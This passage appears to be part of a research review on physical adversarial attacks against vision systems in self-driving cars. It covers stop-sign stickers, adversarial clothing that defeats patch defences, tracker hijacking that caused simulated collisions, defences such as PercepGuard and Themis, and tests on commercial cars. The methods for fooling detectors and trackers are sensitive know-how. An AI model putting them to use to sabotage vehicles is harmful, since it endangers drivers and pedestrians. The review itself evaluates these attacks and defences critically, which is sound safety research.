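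| Faster R-CNN, digital | 99% | 93% | 94% | 74% |

A sign without a pole in a laboratory is much easier to hide from a detector than a complete sign beside a road. Zhao and colleagues used this finding to improve the attack by computing the patterns on signs placed realistically in photographs of roads. This raised the success rate against YOLOv3 in filmed tests from 31% to 53%. In a separate comparison, making the pattern also disturb the detector's intermediate features raised the rate to 60%.

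Outdoors, all the sticker designs for YOLOv3 except the red ones succeeded in more than half of the frames overall and in over 93% of their best 100-frame stretch. Choosing the best stretch after filming makes the attack look more consistent than it usually is, and even in that stretch the detector may have found the sign in up to seven frames.

Zhao and colleagues also used a phone to film from a car, starting 25 metres from the sign. On a straight road, the hiding attack succeeded on 75% of frames at 6 km/h and 72% at 30 km/h. When the car turned left at a crossroads, the rates were 64% and 60%. The appearing attack succeeded on 63% to 81% of frames. Speed had no consistent effect, but at 30 km/h a car covers 25 metres in three seconds, so each approach gives only about 90 frames.

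### Visible patterns and simpler sabotage

People can see all these sign patterns. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), attacks on detectors need changes large enough for the camera to capture. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another printed attack on Faster R-CNN, acknowledges that a person would probably notice its patterns but still recognise the stop sign.

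*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions the threat from printed patterns that hide stop signs from detectors, because an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it over with far less effort and expertise. A self-driving car must cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow over and detectors make ordinary mistakes. This weakens the case for treating hidden stop signs as a new danger, but simpler sabotage would be easier to notice and repair. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to resemble graffiti, which might stay in place longer.

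### Patterns on people and the problem of cloth

Simen Thys and colleagues (2019) introduced the first printed patch for hiding people from a detector, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. The attack places the patch on each person in a set of photographs, finds the highest detection score in each image, and changes the patch to lower that score. As with the sign attacks, random changes in position, rotation, brightness and contrast make the patch less dependent on one view.

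A flat patch loses its effect when the wearer turns away. In 2022, Zhanhao Hu and colleagues printed a repeating pattern across whole garments to cover more viewing angles. In 2023, they optimised camouflage-like clothing on a 3D model of a person viewed from many directions.

Clothing also deforms. If lens distortion is small, a perspective transformation with eight parameters determines where every part of a flat sign appears in the image. Eight parameters are not enough for cloth, which can stretch at the shoulder while it folds at the waist. A fold can also hide part of the pattern and bring two distant parts next to each other.

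Suppose a shirt has four vertical stripes, alternately light and dark, and each lowers a detector's score by one point if it appears where the attacker expects it. If the person score is three points above the threshold, the full pattern hides the wearer. But a fold that covers the width of one stripe shifts everything to its right, putting light areas where the attacker expected dark ones. If the last two stripes then raise the score by one point each, the four effects cancel and the detector finds the wearer.

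Kaidi Xu and colleagues addressed this problem in *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020) by modelling how cloth deforms while they computed the pattern. A common model of such deformation, which Hu's team used in 2023, is the thin plate spline. It moves a point p on the cloth to

f(p) = Ap + b + Σᵢ wᵢ U(‖p − cᵢ‖), where U(r) = r² log r.

The matrix A and the vector b stretch, turn and shift the whole cloth. The control points cᵢ are spread across it, and the weights wᵢ set how it bends around them. The attacker chooses new positions for the control points, and the spline is the smoothest surface that passes through them. Optimising over many random choices favours patterns that still work when parts of the cloth shift relative to each other. With 25 control points, each deformation has 50 coordinates, far more than the eight numbers needed for a flat sign. The spline describes smooth bending better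 than deep folds, because it doesn't remove the parts of the pattern that a fold would hide.

### Defences that look for patches

A visible pattern gives the defender something to find. Zhang and colleagues tested nine defences, most of which look for suspicious areas in the image or limit unusual values inside the detector:

- LGS weakens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply.
- IDBD and Jedi look for areas with high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict. Jedi then fills these areas in.
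- SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained to find patches.
- FNC limits the size of the detector's internal features, which patches tend to enlarge. APE does this only in suspicious areas.
- UDF surrounds the image with a frame trained to counteract patches.
- Adversarial training, taken from the work of Li, Chen and Hu, makes the detector resist changes of up to four gray levels. It was not designed for patches.

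Simple image processing is unlikely to be a sufficient defense. Lu and colleagues found that either shrinking and enlarging the image or smoothing it restored detection in all ten tests of small single-image perturbations, but had little effect on the large patterns that worked across views.

Zhang and colleagues first tested how patch size affects FNC, using digital patches on photographs of people. With a patch of the usual size, the average precision for detecting people was above 53% with FNC and 37.3% without a defence. When they made the patch's sides 1.5 times as long and optimised it against FNC, FNC no longer helped. A board of that size would be awkward to carry, so they turned to clothing, which covers more of the body.

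They optimised the clothing on a rendered person in front of 376 backgrounds and shifted the pattern slightly at random to allow for different body shapes. They then had four sets of shirts and trousers made. Three sets each targeted one version of Faster R-CNN (undefended, adversarially trained or protected by FNC), and the fourth targeted all three together.

In each set, two actors turned around in front of a camera. An attack succeeded on a frame if no person box with a confidence above 0.5 overlapped the actor by more than half. The table gives the success rates for three of the sets.

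| Defence on Faster R-CNN | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for the adversarially trained detector | Clothes made for all three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| FNC | 95.3% | 46.9% | 98.4% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| IDBD | 25.0% | 50.8% | 69.5% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| APE | 92.2% | 65.6% | 94.5% |
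| UDF | 72.7% | 71.1% | 81.3% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 83.6% | 87.5% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |

The clothes made for all three versions defeated every defence on most frames. Seven of the nine defences were not used to design the clothes, so the attacker does not need to know which defence is in use. The rates with SAC and NAPGuard were exactly the same as with no defence, probably because neither detected the clothing as a patch.

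Clothes designed to fool the undefended detector succeeded on only 5.5% of frames against the adversarially trained detector, but clothes designed against that detector succeeded on 76.6%. Testing a defence only with an existing patch can therefore greatly overstate how well it works.

The defences generally worked best when the actor stood sideways, with less of the pattern in view. From the front, the clothes made for all three versions succeeded on more than 80% of frames against every defence. Most defences improved at greater distances, but the average success rate over all angles stayed above 20% against each of them.

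The reported rates are all multiples of 1/128, so each probably comes from 128 frames of the two actors. The paper gives no filmed results for ordinary clothes, and the filmed tests cover only Faster R-CNN. These limits hardly weaken the evidence for the large failures, but they make small differences between defences unreliable.

### A detector that changes with every frame

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to deny the attacker a fixed target by randomizing the detector. For each frame, a small network turns random numbers into ten slightly different versions of YOLO. The same numbers determine how AdROD shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image before passing it to each version. A patch that hides an object from one version may not hide it from another, so the versions tend to disagree about an attacked object. AdROD-I uses this disagreement to decide which uncertain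 boxes to keep. AdROD-II normally runs one detector and creates the others only when a tracked object suddenly disappears.

The main comparison used digitally inserted patterns. Ten attacks on stop signs, people, traffic lights and cars succeeded on 38% to 91% of images without a defence and on 9% to 29% with AdROD-I. A detector adversarially trained on attacked stop signs resisted all four stop-sign attacks slightly better than AdROD-I did, but the two attacks on people still succeeded against it on 65% and 68% of images.

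Wu and colleagues also filmed a printed patch on a stop sign from an approaching vehicle. Against ordinary YOLO, the patch had no effect from 20 to 12 metres, but succeeded on 78% of frames from 12 to 8 metres, all frames from 8 to 4 metres, and 46% of frames at closer range. Its average success rate was 2.5% against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II.

The defence was less effective in a vehicle security contest, where an outside team filmed two patches from a car travelling at 20 km/h. One patch succeeded on 75.9% of frames without a defence, 31.0% with AdROD-I and 34.5% with AdROD-II. The other succeeded on 71.9%, 21.9% and 34.4%, respectively. These percentages are consistent with totals of only 29 and 32 frames, or about three seconds of video for each patch.

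Wu and colleagues used only digital patterns to test attackers who knew about AdROD. The most successful of these attackers raised the success rate on stop signs from 19.5% to 25.7%. But when the attacker optimised the patch against ten simulated versions of the detector instead of two, the rate fell to between 15.3% and 18.4%. An attacker who knows about the defence should do at least as well as one who ignores it, so the search probably missed stronger patches. Wu and colleagues interpret the fall as evidence that varied detectors are hard to attack together. Both explanations may be true, but attackers have often broken defences that rely on randomness.

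AdROD-I also takes about 13 times as long as a single detector. It processed 5.4 frames per second on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles. AdROD-II averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack and 68.7 otherwise, but it cannot respond to an object that the ordinary detector has never found.

### What a few videos can show

Filming includes the effects of the printer, the light and the camera, which digital tests only approximate. It can change both the success rate and which defence looks best. In Zhang and colleagues' digital test of the clothes made for all three versions, Jedi kept the highest average precision, but four other defences did better on film. The researchers suspect that unrealistic rendering had helped Jedi in the digital test.

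A filmed test usually covers only a few places and printed objects, and its frames are not independent trials. Eykholt and colleagues' outdoor stickers hid the sign from YOLOv2 in 146 of 230 frames, or 63.5%. The margin of error would be about six percentage points if the frames were independent, but they came from one short recording with the same print, background and weather.

A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames in the recording and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Even if ρ were only 0.1, the 230 frames would count as about ten independent ones, and the margin of error would grow to about 30 points. Estimating ρ requires comparing results across recordings, so one recording is not enough.

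Separate drives would provide better evidence, especially if researchers varied the road, light and print and filmed an unaltered sign of the same size on each drive. They would need many drives, because if an attack succeeded on nine of ten, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

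## Attacks on tracking and driving software, tested on recorded and simulated drives

In a self-driving car, a tracker links the object detector's boxes into paths, and a planner uses these paths to set the car's route and speed. How often a printed pattern fools the detector in individual frames therefore does not show how often a car would run a stop sign or hit a pedestrian. Measuring that requires testing the rest of the driving software as well, which researchers have mostly done with recorded video and simulators.

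### How a tracker works

The usual tracker in driving software repeats four steps for every frame:

1. Predict: add each object's stored velocity to its last position to estimate where it should be now.
2. Match: pair the predicted boxes with the detector's new boxes so that they overlap as much as possible, and reject pairs that overlap too little.
3. Update: move each matched object's stored position part of the way towards the detected box, and correct its velocity in the same direction.
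4. Create and delete: start a new path only after the detector has found an unmatched object in H frames in a row, and delete a path after R frames without a match. Until then, the path continues at its stored velocity.

A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, makes the prediction and updates it with new detections. One of its settings determines how much weight the detections get relative to the prediction.

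Jia and colleagues use a recommended configuration that sets H to 0.2 seconds of video and R to two seconds. At 30 frames per second, the tracker creates a path after 6 frames of detections and deletes it after 60 frames without one. Brief false detections therefore never become paths, and an object that the detector misses for a second keeps its path. They base their claim that a hiding attack needs a success rate of over 98% on the 60-frame limit.

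Some driving systems delete paths much sooner. According to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, takes 4 frames to create a path and 6 to delete one, while Autoware, also open-source, takes 3 and 5. At 20 frames per second, six frames last 0.3 seconds. The 98% requirement is specific to one tracker configuration.

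### Shifting the box instead of removing it

Jia and colleagues' own attack, tracker hijacking, makes the detector lose the real box and report a similar one slightly to the side. The false box still overlaps the tracker's predicted box enough to match, so the tracker registers sideways motion. The attacker then only has to hide the object for a frame or two while the tracked path drifts away.

In this invented example, a car ahead stays at horizontal position 400, and its box is 100 pixels wide. The tracker accepts a match if its stored box and the detected box share at least 0.3 of the area they cover together. It then moves the stored position halfway to the detected position and adds the same amount to the velocity.

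| Frame | Detector reports | Predicted position | Overlap | Stored position and velocity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, attacked | False box at 440 | 400 | 0.43, match | 420, moving 20 pixels per frame |
| 2, attacked | Nothing | 440 | None | 440, moving 20 pixels per frame |
| 3, attack over | Car at 400 | 460 | 0.25, no match | 460, moving 20 pixels per frame |

If the attack had stopped after frame 1, the real box would have overlapped the prediction by 0.43 in frame 2, and the tracker would have matched it again. One more frame of drift prevents that match.

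The detector works correctly from frame 3 onwards, but the tracker's rules for handling detector mistakes now prolong the error. The tracker keeps the false path for up to 60 frames because it treats a path with no matching detection as a real object that the detector has briefly missed. The real car has no path, so the tracker treats it as a possible false detection and ignores it until it has appeared in six frames.

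Changing either setting reduces one weakness but worsens another. With a smaller R, the tracker removes the false path sooner, but simply hiding an object becomes easier. With a smaller H, the tracker restores the real car sooner but turns more false detections into paths.

Jia and colleagues describe two forms of the attack. In a move-in attack, a patch on a parked car can shift its tracked path into the lane, so that an approaching vehicle brakes unnecessarily. In a move-out attack, a patch on the car ahead can shift its tracked path off the road, so that the vehicle behind may drive into the car. With the recommended settings, the false path lasts two seconds in a move-in attack (28 metres of travel at 50 km/h), while the real car goes untracked for only 0.2 seconds in a move-out attack (less than three metres).

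They sampled 100 clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of driving videos, and chose 20 by hand, ten for each use. They inserted patches digitally, with full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3. An attack succeeded if the tracker could no longer match the target's real box to any existing path when the attack ended. Success took two to three frames on average. Fooling the detector in a single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the Kalman filter gave new detections. Move-in needed fewer frames because a parked car appears to move away from the lane as the camera approaches, so pushing it toward the lane creates a larger error.

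Hijacking succeeded in nearly 100% of cases when the attack fooled the detector in three consecutive frames. An earlier attack that only hid the object succeeded in at most about 25% of cases before the point when the tracker deletes a missing object's track. Hiding sometimes worked that early because the camera car turned while the object was missing, so the object reappeared away from its predicted position.

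The figure of nearly 100% applies only when the patch fools the detector in all three frames. It measures how vulnerable the tracker is to a well-placed false box, not how often a patch can produce one. The test also did not go beyond the tracker, so it could not show whether a vehicle would have braked or crashed.

### Later attacks on trackers

Producing the false box was the hard part. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ControlLoc*, repeated Jia and colleagues' attack with Apollo's tracker and four detectors. It succeeded on 8.3% of attempts against YOLOX and 24.8% against the other three. The original attack minimises a weighted sum of two losses, one for removing the real box and one for creating the false box. The object disappeared from the detector's output when the second loss had a low weight, and the real box stayed or several boxes appeared when it had a high weight.

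ControlLoc first makes the false box appear and the real one disappear, and adjusts the false box's position and shape only while both conditions hold. It also searches for the best place on the vehicle to put the patch. With the amount of computation held fixed, this search raised the success rate from 20% to 85%.

Across four detectors, four trackers and clips from two driving datasets, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time and needed an average of 2.8 frames. The attacker knew the detector's parameters but not the tracker's. A printed patch on the back of a car hijacked Apollo's tracker in 77.5% of 40 filmed clips, and none of the clips without a patch produced the same error.

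Ma and colleagues then ran Apollo in a driving simulator at 20 and 40 km/h to test the consequences. Move-in caused an unnecessary emergency stop in 91% of 80 runs, and move-out caused a collision in 71% of 80. Neither happened without an attack. The researchers fed Apollo a hijacked path modelled on their filmed results instead of rendering the patch in the simulator. In dim light, move-in had succeeded in 70% of the filmed clips but caused a stop in 95% of the simulated runs, so the simulation probably shows what follows a successful hijacking, not how often a patch on the road would cause an accident.

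Hijacking is less effective in crowds. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces an attack that swaps the paths of two people as they cross, and compares it with hijacking and hiding. When the two people's boxes overlap, a perturbation moves each detected position towards the other person's path. Once the tracker has confused the two, later frames reinforce the mistake because each path now matches a real person.

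The table gives success rates against ByteTrack, one of the trackers in the ControlLoc tests. The attacks were white-box and digital, and could alter at most 20 frames.

| Pedestrian videos | Hiding | Hijacking | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2DMOT15 | 85.1% | 81.9% | 89.9% |
| MOT17 | 70.4% | 67.5% | 91.1% |
| MOT20 (dense crowds) | 61.9% | 58.7% | 94.8% |

Swapping needed only about four frames on average. Hiding succeeded far more often than the 25% seen on driving clips, even though such trackers typically keep a lost path for about 30 frames. One likely reason is that Lin and colleagues counted only people whose boxes overlapped someone else's. When the detector loses such a person, the tracker can attach their path to a neighbour. Whether hijacking works better than hiding therefore depends on the scene as well as the tracker.

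More recent work has extended attacks on trackers to physical objects. *PapMOT* (2025) presents a physical patch attack on pedestrian trackers and leaves driving to future work. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) uses an object's trajectory to transfer its identity in the tracker. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, lists four attacks on trackers that follow several objects, of which only ControlLoc is physical.

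All these attacks depend on a separate tracker. An end-to-end driving model, which plans the car's path directly from camera images, may have no fixed rule for when to start or stop tracking an object. The success rates against trackers do not show whether such a model would be easier or harder to mislead over several frames.

### Stop signs in simulated drives

Wang and colleagues tested whether printed patterns that hide a stop sign from a detector would make a car drive past the sign. They used the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, the patterns of Zhao and colleagues, and a later attack by Wei Jia and colleagues. They printed the signs at full size, placed them beside a road and filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away to get a detection rate for each of nine distance ranges.

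In the simulator, the software started with the sign's true position and randomly dropped detections at the rate measured for each distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard controllers for speed and steering. The car approached at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed.

None of the five combinations of attack and detector ever made the car run the stop sign, although the most successful one had hidden the sign in 71.2% of frames. The attacks worked best when the car was far from the sign, but the car could still stop if it detected the sign later. At 30 mph, it needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, YOLOv3 still detected the sign bearing Zhao and colleagues' pattern in 90.4% of frames, more than enough for the tracker to start following it.

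The 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect. It comes from the stickers against YOLOv2, which could not detect even an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same nine distance ranges, YOLOv2 missed the ordinary sign about 66% of the time, so the stickers added only about five percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks around the car's approach. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns for sign sizes drawn evenly from a range, but a moving car does not see all sizes equally often. A sign of real width L at distance D appears s = Lf/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the car drives at speed v and the camera takes η frames per second, the number of frames F recorded by the time the sign reaches width s grows at the rate

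dF/ds = ηLf/(vs²).

The car therefore records about four times as many frames in which the sign is close to 40 pixels wide as frames in which it is close to 80. The redesigned attacks sample sign widths in this proportion. They also exclude distances at which the car can no longer stop or the detector would miss an ordinary sign. This leaves a critical range in which hiding the sign can change what the car does.

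The table gives the share of frames in which the attack hid the sign within this range, and the share of runs in which the redesigned attack made the car pass the stop line. The original attacks never made the car pass the line in these tests.

| Attack and detector | Sign hidden, original | Sign hidden, redesigned | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt, YOLOv2 | 33.1% | 84.6% | 100% | excluded | excluded |
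| Wei Jia, YOLOv3 | 33.8% | 65.6% | 40% | 100% | excluded |
| Wei Jia, YOLOv5 | 26.6% | 57.4% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The average violation rate was about 70%. Using only the new distribution of sizes gave 20%, and using only the critical range gave 28%. The 10% for YOLOv5 at 25 mph required an extra term that made the pattern smoother. Faster cars were easier to attack because they have to start braking farther from the sign, where it looks smaller and is easier to hide.

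Wang and colleagues excluded speeds at which the car also ran an ordinary sign, although their first set of results shows no violations for ordinary signs at any of the three speeds. Each rate in the table comes from only ten runs, and even zero violations in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

Hard braking is also part of why the original attacks were harmless. The stopping distances of about 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph correspond to a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the maximum in a later test. At 3.4 metres per second squared, stopping from 35 mph takes about 36 metres. With this gentler braking, Wei Jia and colleagues' original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. The redesigned attack caused violations in every run with either tracker's settings.

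The simulation may also understate the danger because it dropped detections independently, using the measured detection rates but not the order of hits and misses. Real misses tend to come in runs, and it takes a run of misses to make the tracker delete a path or to stop it from creating one.

In a separate test, the researchers digitally inserted the pattern from *Adversarial T-shirt!* into video of a pedestrian. The original pattern led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs on average, and the redesigned one in 82%. The paper gives no collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt. Still, an attack designed only to fool a detector may affect the car's driving when the target is a pedestrian. The finding that such attacks have no effect on driving should not be extended beyond the stop signs tested.

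### Checking whether an object moves like its label

A sequence of frames also gives the defender information that a single image lacks. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, describes PercepGuard, a defence that compares an object's label with its motion. A recurrent network predicts the type of object from only the position, height and width of its box in successive frames. If the detector labels an object a person but the box is wide and moves like a car's, the system raises an alarm.

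In tests on recorded drives, PercepGuard detected up to 99% of patch attacks that changed an object's label, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. An attacker who knows about PercepGuard can design a patch that also makes a car's bounding box tall and narrow, like a person's. Detection fell to 85.6% against these adaptive attacks. Man and colleagues then gave PercepGuard's network the speed of the camera car and the object's speed relative to it. With this information, the network can flag a supposed pedestrian that keeps pace with fast traffic, even if its box is shaped like a person's. This raised detection of adaptive attacks to 99% in simulated drives. In physical tests with a monitor or projector, the system detected 43 of 45 attacks, some of them adaptive.

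If a 5% false-alarm rate applies to each tracked object, a car that passes 100 vehicles and pedestrians would raise about five false alarms. It could not safely brake hard at each one.

PercepGuard also covers only attacks that change an object's label. If an attack hides the object, there are no boxes to check. After a tracker hijacking, the false path is still labeled "car" and may resemble a car changing lanes, so PercepGuard would probably miss it.

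Several later defences use related checks. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) reports that adaptive attackers needed perturbations 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on trackers. That would make a faint digital attack much easier to notice, but it may matter less for a printed patch, whose pixels can already take any value. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues) combines several kinds of reasoning to detect wrong labels. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) evaluates whether a disguised uncrewed vessel's motion fits its label.

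### Following a suspect area between frames

*Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) presents Themis, a system designed to flag attacks and restore the correct detections. Themis locates the strongest responses in the detector's first layer, which usually form one tight cluster in images with an adversarial patch but are scattered in ordinary images. It then covers the suspect areas and runs the detector again to check whether the output changes.

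Covering these areas raised the detection rate for attacked objects from 17.9% to 72.8%, and the detector still found 97.4% of objects in clean images. Running the detector several times on every frame would be too slow for live video, so Themis performs the full search only on selected key frames. Between key frames, it estimates how the pixels have moved and shifts the suspect area to match.

The complete system raised mean average precision under attack from 0.03 to 0.66, and its special-purpose hardware added about 1% to the cost of the chip design. Han and colleagues state that the search for suspect areas also works against a white-box attacker who knows the defence. However, the search relies on the patch being small and compact, so the adversarial clothes that defeated other patch finders would be a harder test because their pattern covers most of the body.

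Reusing results between key frames creates a risk similar to that of the tracker's rules. If Themis misses a patch in a key frame, it has no suspect area to follow, so the attack can continue until the next full search. More frequent searches would shorten that period but require more computation.

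## Tests on products in use

The simulated drives used Apollo, whose rules for creating and deleting paths are public. Car makers and most companies that sell forgery detectors keep their software secret. Attackers who target a product, and researchers who test one, are therefore usually limited to transfer attacks. The researchers see only the final output, such as a sign on the dashboard or a score on a web page.

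### Stop signs and speed limits in four cars

Wang and colleagues, who proved the advantage of appearing attacks in cars with a sign memory, also ran what they describe as the first large-scale test on commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. Car 1 recognises stop signs, cars 3 and 4 recognise speed limits, and car 2 recognises both. The paper does not identify the cars, under an agreement with the manufacturers.

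The researchers chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred between academic models in physical tests: the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, the patterns of Zhao and colleagues, and the attack by Wei Jia and colleagues. They computed each attack on two source models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. With five sign functions, this made 30 combinations.

The cars approached the signs at 5 mph from about 50 metres away on the roof of a car park, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. All four cars displayed unaltered signs on every drive. The table gives the number of drives on which the attack succeeded.

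| Attack and source model | Transfer rate in the original paper | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Cars 2, 3 and 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt, YOLOv5 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Eykholt, Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Zhao, YOLOv5 | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Zhao, Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Wei Jia, YOLOv5 | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
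| Wei Jia, Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both defeated the stop sign function of car 2 on every drive. The attack with the highest published transfer rate never worked, although Wei Jia and colleagues had reported a success against one unnamed commercial car.

The 6.67% and the 51.6% are measured differently. The original papers mostly averaged success over frames, while a drive counts as a success only if the sign is missing from the display at the decisive moment. Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three because nobody had published the code, but under the original conditions their versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers.

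Three drives are too few to determine the success rate of any single combination, since no successes in three is compatible with a true rate of up to 63%. The 84 failed drives together are much stronger evidence that these attacks seldom transfer to these cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. To get that figure, they added up the sales of five brands, one of which they did not test, and assumed that all models of a brand behave like the one they drove.

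The signs stood on a roof, so the cars could not have known about them from a map. On a public road, a car that combined its camera with map data might resist a hiding attack better. Wang and colleagues found no evidence on the websites or in the manuals of the brands they tested that the cars combine the two.

### Cars that remember signs

To test how long the cars keep a detection, the researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past where the sign had been. In every trial, Cars 2, 3 and 4 still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds. They cleared it only after passing its position. Car 1 had dropped it within 20 seconds. By comparison, a tracker typically drops an object within three seconds.

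With such a memory, hiding attacks face the all-frames rule and appearing attacks the any-frame rule, applied to stretches of road. Let d be the distance over which the car can detect an ordinary sign, v the car's speed, and t the shortest time it needs to detect and store a sign. The car then has m = d/(vt) chances to store it. If the researcher measures the attack in n distance ranges of equal length, and fᵢ is the share of frames in range i on which it succeeds, the estimated success rates per approach are

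hiding: Π fᵢ^(m/n)

appearing: 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n).

The exponent m/n is the number of chances in each range. At 25 mph, a car that needs 0.45 seconds to store a sign has one chance every five metres. With five-metre ranges, the exponent is therefore 1, and the hiding rate is the product of the measured rates.

Wang and colleagues applied the formula to printed stop signs, using the same detectors the attacker had used to compute the patterns. They averaged the result over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack hid the sign, followed by the calculated rate per approach.

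| Distance from the sign | Eykholt | Zhao | Wei Jia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Mean over ranges | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Calculated rate per approach | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only a tenth of frames between 5 and 10 metres. If the attack had one chance in each of the six distance ranges and had to succeed in all of them, the 5–10 metre range would limit its success rate to 10%, and multiplying all six rates gives 0.65%. Wang and colleagues summarise their finding as a fall in success rate from about 50–90% to 6.6% or less, which is true of two of the three attacks. The third, by Zhao and colleagues,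 keeps about half of its measured rate because it has no comparably weak range.

The same rule helps appearing attacks. Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack fooled the detector it was designed for in only about a third as many frames as their hiding attack did, but its calculated success rate per approach was higher, at 87.6% compared with 45.1%. Against six other detectors, the rates per approach were 64.2% for the appearing attack and 12.4% for the hiding attack. Refinements matter less when one success is enough. Nesting one pattern inside another raised a simpler appearing attack's average success rate per frame by 22 percentage points, but its rate per approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

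A defence against hiding attacks needs to restore detection of the sign only once during the approach, while a defence against appearing attacks has to suppress the false sign every time it could be detected.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the memory may be a major reason so few attacks worked on the cars, but some of their results are evidence against this. Car 1 showed no long memory, yet all six attacks on it failed. Car 2, which has the memory, is the only car that an attack defeated. Another possible reason is that the detectors in the cars differ too much from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN for most patterns to transfer.

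The slow approach also made the attacks less likely to succeed. In the earlier example of an attack that succeeds in 90% of one-second stretches, lowering the speed from 25 to 5 mph cuts the success rate over the whole approach from 75% to 24%, because the slower car has five times as many chances to store the sign. Some of the attacks that failed on the roof might therefore work at normal speed. The two that succeeded must have fooled car 2 almost continuously, because at 5 mph an attack has to work in about 95% of one-second stretches to succeed on half of its approaches.

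All these per-approach rates are calculated. The researchers tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so they did not confirm on a commercial system that appearing attacks are easier.

### Altered speed limits on a test track

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, reported a much higher success rate with a different kind of attack. Working at Harman International, a car electronics company, they altered speed limit signs so that a car would read a different speed. They had no access to the car's software and computed the alterations using classifiers they had trained themselves.

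The researchers first displayed about 1,500 designs on a television and photographed them from various distances and angles. They kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it classified the unaltered sign correctly. They chose a smaller set of these by hand, printed them at full size, and drove one commercial car past the signs at 30 to 70 km/h.

About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The researchers counted a sign as successful if the car read the wrong speed they had chosen, or if its sign recognition system froze for about a minute, which they had not expected and could not explain. They counted no reaction as a failure because they considered ignoring a suspicious sign a valid defence. Wang and colleagues would have counted no reaction as a success, so the 2019 rate would have been at least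 as high by their measure.

How the signs were chosen probably explains much of the gap between 40% and 6.67%. Morgulis and colleagues tested only designs that had already transferred to a second model, while Wang and colleagues printed one design for each combination of attack, source model and sign. It is unknown what share of all 1,500 designs would have fooled the car, but Morgulis and colleagues had first guessed below 5%. The 2019 test also used a single, older car and an attack that changes a sign's meaning instead of hiding the sign. In a car that stores sign readings, the outcome of such an attack depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one.

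In both studies, a given sign fooled a given car on nearly every drive or on almost none. So even if the average success rate across many signs and cars is low, a few signs may reliably fool one car model, which may be common on the road.

### Commercial detectors of generated images

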